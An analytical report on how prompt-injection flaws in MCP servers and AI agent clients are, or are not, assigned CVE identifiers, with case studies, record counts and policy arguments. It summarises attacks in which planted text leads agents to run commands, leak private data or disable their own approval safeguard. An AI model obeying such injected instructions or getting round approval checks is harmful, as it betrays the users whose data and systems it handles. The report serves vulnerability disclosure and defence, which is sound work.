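The simplest case is injected text that triggers an ordinary coding flaw. MCP Calculate Server, a small mathematics server, passed expressions to eval(), which runs any code it receives. A planted instruction could make a model send code to the server instead of a sum. CVE-2026-44717, as reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the server as the product, versions before 0.1.1 as affected and version 0.1.1 as the fix. The injection only delivers the attack, so a CNA can assign the flaw a CVE without taking a view on language models.

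The second case is an agent that misuses a tool working as designed. Suppose an email server offers a "send" tool, and a planted message makes the agent forward the user's inbox. The tool sends a valid message to a valid address, so the server has no flawed version and nothing to fix.

A CVE record is also unlikely to name the model as the vulnerable product. NVIDIA argues that a model under attack is applying its parameters as trained, and that the failure lies in an application that doesn't detect or limit hostile input. The remaining candidate is the client, which a record could name if the client lets the model send email without a person's approval, especially by default, because CNAs should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities. The affected versions would be those without an approval step, and the fix would be to add one.

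Assigners have given flaws CVE numbers on this basis. Vibe-Trading, an open-source agent, passed model-written commands to a shell without an approval step or a list of permitted commands, so instructions planted in a web page could run commands as root. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces the record, CVE-2026-114107, which lists versions from 0.1.0 up to the fix in 0.1.7 as affected.

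The python_repl tool in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for building agents, asked for a person's approval before running code unless the non_interactive_mode setting was on. A crafted prompt could get the model to turn that setting on through another tool. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.5 (CVE-2026-78379). The flaw is specific, and a developer can fix it without making the model better at resisting injection.

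The case for assigning a CVE is much weaker if the client asks for approval and the user clicks "yes" without reading, or has turned approval prompts off. A documented warning can be enough to rule out a CVE, as it was for the withdrawn Claude Code record, CVE-2026-35022.

The third case is tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. If someone wrote the server as an attack, the rule on malicious code forbids assigning it a CVE. If an attacker took over a legitimate server and added the instructions, a CNA may treat the change as a vulnerability. The CVE record would then name the altered releases, and the fix would be a clean release.

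A CNA can also assign a CVE for a flaw in the client that accepted the description. OpenHuman, a desktop agent, appears to be an example. According to vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, an aggregator page whose summaries look machine-written, CVE-2026-54140 covers versions before 0.57.13, which put tool names, descriptions and parameters from external MCP servers into the model's input unchanged. OpenHuman had a prompt-injection detector, but it screened only the user's own messages. Version 0.57.13 checks and cleans what servers send.

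| Case | Product a record would name | Affected versions | Fix | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text triggers a coding flaw | The program with the flaw | Those with the faulty code | Correct the code | CVE |
| Agent misuses a working tool; the client has no safeguard | The client | Those without the safeguard | Add a limit or approval step | CVE possible |
| Agent misuses a working tool; the user approved it or turned the safeguard off | None | None | None | Probably no CVE |
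| Poisoned description in a server built as an attack | None | None | Remove the server | No CVE for the server |
| Poisoned description in a hijacked server | The server | The altered releases | Publish a clean release | CVE possible |
| Client passes a poisoned description to the model unchecked | The client | Those without checks | Check or restrict descriptions | CVE possible |

The last row could apply to many products, because every MCP client has to tell the model what the tools do. Under the rule on shared specifications, each client known to handle tool descriptions insecurely would need its own CVE identifier, if a secure way to handle them exists. OpenHuman's record fits that reading, but few other clients seem to have one.

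An attacker may still get past a fix like OpenHuman's with a harmful instruction that looks like a normal part of a description, such as a request to read a certain file first. A CNA could decide that this is only a bypass of an imperfect filter and assign no CVE. The first client release without a filter would then have a CVE, while a later release with a weak filter might not.

### The working group's draft playbook

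The people who run the CVE Program have known about this uncertainty for at least two years. The programme formed its AI Working Group in August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem* by the exposure-management vendor Zafran. The group's task included deciding which aspects of AI systems should be eligible for a CVE. That December, a Board member called it urgent to define limits for AI vulnerabilities, according to minutes from the CVE Program (2024). The member warned that otherwise outside organisations might decide the scope and CVE assignment could become inconsistent.

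The group began with a document on the programme's position. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 8 January describe a plan to agree on the text with the Board and then use it to guide CNAs. Two weeks later, the CVE Program (2025) reported that the group was also working on a survey about CVE assignment, a series of blog posts and clearer AI terminology. By mid-year, according to another set of CVE Program minutes, it was writing a "playbook" for triaging AI-related flaws and assigning identifiers, with a first draft due on 7 July.

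The Board discussed the draft on 1 October 2025. According to the CVE Program's minutes, it was guidance for organisations that release AI products, and it focused on prompt injection and model deserialisation, in which loading a model file can run code hidden inside it. The draft aimed to clarify when flaws like these should receive a CVE identifier. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves.

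That emphasis points towards assigning CVE IDs to flaws in clients and other applications, much as NVIDIA suggests, but the minutes include no test for when prompt injection qualifies. Participants were still asking for precise guidance on telling a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit, and they hadn't decided whether to publish a white paper or a blog post. They broadly supported a proposal to put worked case studies on the CVE website.

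The playbook does not appear to have been published since. The current assignment rules, approved ten months after that meeting, don't replace it. Their sections on identifying and numbering vulnerabilities mention AI only to state that it can't be the sole reason for a decision. Each CNA therefore has to interpret general rules for itself, roughly as the Board member warned.

### The 29 records under CWE-1427

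CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", is the weakness type for prompt injection. It was submitted in June 2024 and entered the CWE catalogue in version 4.16. CIRCL's database had 29 CVE records under it in mid-November 2026.

The November page prints the ten highest-numbered records in full, and a June copy prints ten earlier ones. Those 20 break down as follows, with severity taken from CVSS 3.1 where the record has such a score and from version 4.0 where it doesn't:

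| Breakdown | Group | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Assigner | Salesforce | 4 |
| | VulnCheck | 4 |
| | GitHub | 3 |
| | Amazon | 2 |
| | GitLab | 2 |
| | Eclipse Foundation, INCIBE, Johnson Controls, Tenable, VulDB | 1 each |
| Product | Coding tools, development platforms and their automation | 12 |
| | Other agents and agent toolkits | 4 |
| | Chat assistants | 2 |
| | MCP server | 1 |
| | Building-controls software | 1 |
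| Severity | Critical | 1 |
| | High | 9 |
| | Medium | 9 |
| | Low | 1 |

Only one of the 20 records, for MCP Calculate Server, covers MCP software. The vuln.today page describes four more records under CWE-1427, of which only OpenHuman's tool-description flaw concerns MCP. If all four are among CIRCL's 29, then between two and seven of the 29 concern MCP. The MCP Calculate Server flaw, the clearer MCP case of the two, is a code injection flaw that would have had a CVE even if prompt injection didn't exist.

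Half of the 20 records come from organisations that assigned CVE numbers to flaws in their own products. Salesforce assigned four, covering two coding tools, and Amazon and GitLab assigned two each. For five of the other ten, the maintainer published an advisory that the record cites as confirmation or as a vendor advisory. So in at least three-quarters of the cases, the product's maker accepted that the flaw warranted an announcement. Fifteen of the 20 records also consistently identify a fixed version.

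One exception, the record for the 1millionbot chatbot Millie, contradicts itself. It lists version 3.6.0 both as affected and as containing the fix.

The building-controls record, CVE-2026-106020, almost certainly doesn't belong in CIRCL's total, which falls to 28 without it. The record covers a Johnson Controls installer that an attacker can make load the wrong file, a weakness known as search-order hijacking. The CWE entry for that weakness is CWE-427, so somebody probably typed an extra "1". The record's description repeats the official name of CWE-1427, which makes a Windows-style installer flaw look like an attack on a language model.

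Ten of the 20 records are High or Critical, the same share as in Segal and colleagues' baseline of GitHub advisories, but the scores are not very consistent. Millie's flaw, which lets people use the chatbot for purposes its owner didn't intend, scores 8.7 under CVSS 4.0. A flaw in the LangAlpha agent has the same score, although it could let planted web content make the agent run commands and leak stored secrets. VulnCheck gave Vibe-Trading's command-running flaw 8.8 under CVSS 3.1, but gave 3.7 to a flaw in Vikunja's veans tool that could also lead a coding agent to run commands, through text in a project title.

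Assigners have begun to use the type much more often. Nine of the 29 records came out in the 30 days to 11 November 2026, including the Johnson Controls one. If vuln.today's dates are right, three others did too, so about two-fifths of all the records would have appeared within a month. VulnCheck published four of these recent records. The increase may reflect greater willingness to assign CVE IDs to prompt-injection flaws as well as a rise in the number of flaws.

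### Why 29 is too low

CWE-1427 is narrower than its name suggests. Its guidance says it covers prompts built in a way that stops the model from distinguishing user input from the developer's instructions. According to CIRCL's copy of the guidance, a different weakness type may fit better if the developer built the prompt from third-party content that should not have been trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". In indirect injection, the instructions arrive in a document, web page or tool result rather than from the user. This is the main danger for MCP, whose purpose is to bring in outside content.

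CNAs follow this guidance unevenly. At least six of the 20 records describe indirect injection and still use CWE-1427. A flaw in Eclipse Theia, a code editor, lets file and folder names steer its AI agent. The record for that flaw lists both CWE-1427 and CWE-829 (including functionality from an untrusted source). VulDB's record for DeepSeek-Reasonix lists both CWE-1427 and CWE-349 (accepting untrusted data together with trusted data). A CNA that followed the guidance strictly might have omitted CWE-1427 from both records, and a search for it would then miss them.

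The catalogue also lists CWE-1427 as a more specific form of CWE-77, command injection. An assigner may reasonably choose the broader entry, particularly if the attack ends with a command being run. TrendAI counted CWE-77 in its figure of over 60% for injection in MCP servers, so that figure could include some prompt-injection flaws.

Two well-known cases were missing from CIRCL's June list a year after they became public. They are EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and CVE-2025-34072, a data leak through Anthropic's Slack server. The list is in order of CVE number and has no entries between CVE-2025-10875 and CVE-2025-36730. It also lacks CVE-2026-30615, the Windsurf flaw that OX Security described as prompt injection in April, although that record may have come out later than OX's disclosure.

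Other records name only the result, such as "remote code execution" in an MCP server, and may not mention that the attack would likely come through a web page the model has read. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) uses a system of AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, supply-chain flaws and attacks on AI itself. Such a classifier can find cases filed under another weakness type, but it would need the same checking as the language-model filters behind the MCP totals.

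Databases also disagree on how many records carry the tag. The vuln.today page lists 17, none of them Critical, while CIRCL lists 29, including the Calculate Server record with a score of 9.8. Both counts mostly reflect how often a CNA assigned a CVE ID to such a flaw and then chose this tag, so they are a poor measure of how common prompt injection is.

### Numbered and unnumbered cases

Among the well-known cases, the flaws with CVEs are not consistently more harmful than those without. In EchoLeak, the security firm Aim Labs showed that a single incoming email could make Copilot leak a company's internal data. Microsoft assigned the flaw a CVE even though it made the fix on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. GitLab's CVE-2024-3303 covers a prompt injection that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue. A researcher reported it through GitLab's bug-bounty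 programme, and GitLab fixed it in three release lines in February 2025, more than ten months after reserving the CVE number.

The flaw in the Slack server had no fix. Anthropic had already stopped maintaining the server when Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, showed that an agent under attack could post a link containing private data, which Slack's automatic link preview would then send to the attacker. VulnCheck assigned the CVE identifier. Under CVE rules, CNAs should assign identifiers to flaws in products that no longer receive fixes, and they must mark those records as unsupported.

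Two demonstrations by the security firm Invariant Labs in spring 2025 had similar effects, but neither was assigned a CVE identifier. In one, an attacker planted instructions in a public GitHub issue. An agent connected to GitHub's official MCP server read the issue and copied information from the user's private repositories into a public one. In the other, a malicious MCP server used a tool description to make an agent leak the user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, legitimate WhatsApp server.

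| Case | CVE at disclosure | Whose product could change | Who assigned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | Microsoft's hosted assistant | Microsoft |
| GitLab | CVE-2024-3303 | GitLab's own software | GitLab |
| Slack server | CVE-2025-34072 | The abandoned server | VulnCheck |
| GitHub server | None | The client, or the user's access token | Nobody |
| WhatsApp | None | The client | Nobody |

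EchoLeak has a CVE even though it affected a hosted service, so hosting doesn't explain why other flaws lack one. Big cloud companies have chosen to assign CVEs to some flaws that require no customer action. The CVE Board's minutes from December 2024 mention a Google post on "No Action CVEs", modelled on an earlier Microsoft initiative. The rules leave that choice to the CNA unless the flaw could cause significant harm or others need to act or assess their risk. A flaw can also get a CVE without being fixed, as the Slack case shows.

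Having one product to blame matters more. GitLab made both the AI feature and the system that held the private issue, so it could name its own product and release a patch. In the GitHub case, the server returned an issue the agent requested and then published text the agent sent. Invariant itself described this as a problem of agent design, not a bug in the server's code. The user had supplied a token that covered both public and private repositories, another company's client had let the agent use it, and a model, perhaps from a third company, had followed the planted text.

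A very similar attack does have a CVE. CVE-2026-44246 covers nnU-Net, a tool for analysing medical images, which used a Claude agent to sort new issues on its GitHub page. The project's workflow put the text of each issue straight into the agent's prompt, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it, so a stranger could steer the agent, which could comment on and relabel the issue. Version 2.4.1 fixed the flaw. The damage was smaller than in the GitHub demonstration, but the flaw was an unsafe setting in a specific file, and a maintainer was responsible for that file.

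It is also hard to assign a CVE in the WhatsApp case because only the client could receive one. The WhatsApp server worked normally, and the rules exclude servers built as attacks. Invariant demonstrated the attack in the spring of 2025, well over a year before OpenHuman's CVE record for the same general weakness. That record suggests that a willing CNA could have assigned CVEs to affected clients all along.

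A flaw can get a CVE over the vendor's objection if another assigner is willing to issue one. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 7 January describe a dispute over an unnamed product, which may have had nothing to do with AI. The vendor's CNA did not at first consider the reported problem a vulnerability, but a second CNA took up the researcher's case and eventually published the record itself. Board members also explained that the 72-hour period for assigning an identifier starts only after someone determines that a vulnerability exists. For prompt injection, making that determination is the difficult part, and it has no firm deadline.

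### Arguments for and against numbering more of them

Zafran argues for more identifiers because, without them, problems specific to AI take longer to get from discovery to a fix. Companies use CVE numbers to match warnings with the software they run and to check that somebody has dealt with each one. Zafran sells tools for managing vulnerabilities and benefits from a fuller list, but its argument holds for products like Vibe-Trading, where a scanner can flag the old version so that its owner can update it. The argument doesn't hold for the GitHub demonstration, because users warned about every version of GitHub's server would have no update to install, and those who removed the server could be attacked in the same way through another one.

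Most of the CVE records under CWE-1427 describe something specific that the developer left out or got wrong. Vibe-Trading had no approval step, and Strands let the model switch one off. CVE records are meant to document such differences between products. The objection to assigning these CVEs is that prompt injection is a general property of language models, so a CVE for each affected product would repeat the same fact thousands of times. This objection has some merit when a record shows only that an agent can be misled. For example, OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, has a CVE because users could get its chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. Many chatbots would do the same, and the record lists no fix.

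Prompt-injection flaws are also hard to test, because the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next, or stop working when the developer changes the model. The CWE entry advises developers to run each test several times and repeat the tests whenever they adopt a new model. A record that lists only software versions may therefore be wrong about who is at risk. Tenable's record for Windsurf names both the version and the model. Requiring approval for actions works with any model, but a fix that relies on the model's resistance may not work with the next one.

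Assigning more identifiers would also add work for the CVE Program, which already has too much. Cybersecurity Dive reports that AI-generated bug reports, some of them completely inaccurate, are flooding the program. The program's Board had discussed the problem in October 2025, and the minutes list unconfirmed AI-assisted findings among the causes of rising noise. The Board sent the question to the AI Working Group, which was also writing the playbook. Prompt-injection reports would be among the harder ones to check, because a convincing chat transcript is weak evidence that the attack would work again.

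According to the CVE Program's notes on the July 2026 forum, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that CVE exists to solve a naming problem, so a growing catalogue is not in itself a sign of trouble. This addresses the complaint about large totals but not the one about staff time, because CNAs of last resort, which are already under strain, would get many of the cases in which no vendor accepts responsibility.

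The arguments on both sides mostly support a distinction that some assigners already seem to make. A CVE is useful when a change to a named product, such as a required approval, a narrower permission or a blocked link preview, would stop the harmful action whatever the model does. It is much less useful when the only remedy is a model that is harder to fool. The flaws in OpenHuman's handling of background tasks would qualify by this test. According to vuln.today, CVE-2026-54142 covers background agents that could send emails or post messages in response to injected text, because the approval system treated anything outside a chat as already authorised.

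The GitHub case would remain borderline. A client could block data from being sent from a private repository to a public one within the same session, and its maker could classify the lack of that block as a vulnerability. But makers don't have to classify it that way, and a competitor with the same gap might not.

### Other identifiers and catalogues

Zafran lists several efforts to record AI risks outside the CVE system. OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications describes broad risks such as prompt injection. MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' techniques against AI systems. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is building a classification of failures at different stages of development. These help developers anticipate problems, but a company can't use a risk category or a technique to find out whether the client it uses needs an update.

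None of the 20 CVE records under CWE-1427 links to an entry in AVID, ATLAS or the OWASP list. Seven link to a GitHub security advisory, which makes GitHub's GHSA identifiers the most widely used alternative among these records. A maintainer can publish an advisory without asking a CNA whether prompt injection counts as a vulnerability, and *Exposed by Design* shows that MCP researchers already use GHSA identifiers on a large scale. An advisory still belongs to a package or repository, so it suits a client that lacks a safeguard but not a problem spread across three companies' products.

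European alternatives to CVE haven't widened the coverage so far. CIRCL displays a GCVE number beside each of the 20 records, but it is the CVE number with a different prefix. VulDB gives the DeepSeek-Reasonix flaw its own number, but that flaw also has a CVE. Private databases can also keep entries for flaws that a CNA has rejected, as happened with Claude Code.

The closest thing to a public register of injection attacks that belong to no single product is a catalogue of demonstrations, such as the Vulnerable MCP Project or *mcp-security-workshop*. Entries in these catalogues don't have to name an affected version, and without one a scanner can't match an entry to installed software. Nobody is responsible for marking entries as fixed, either.
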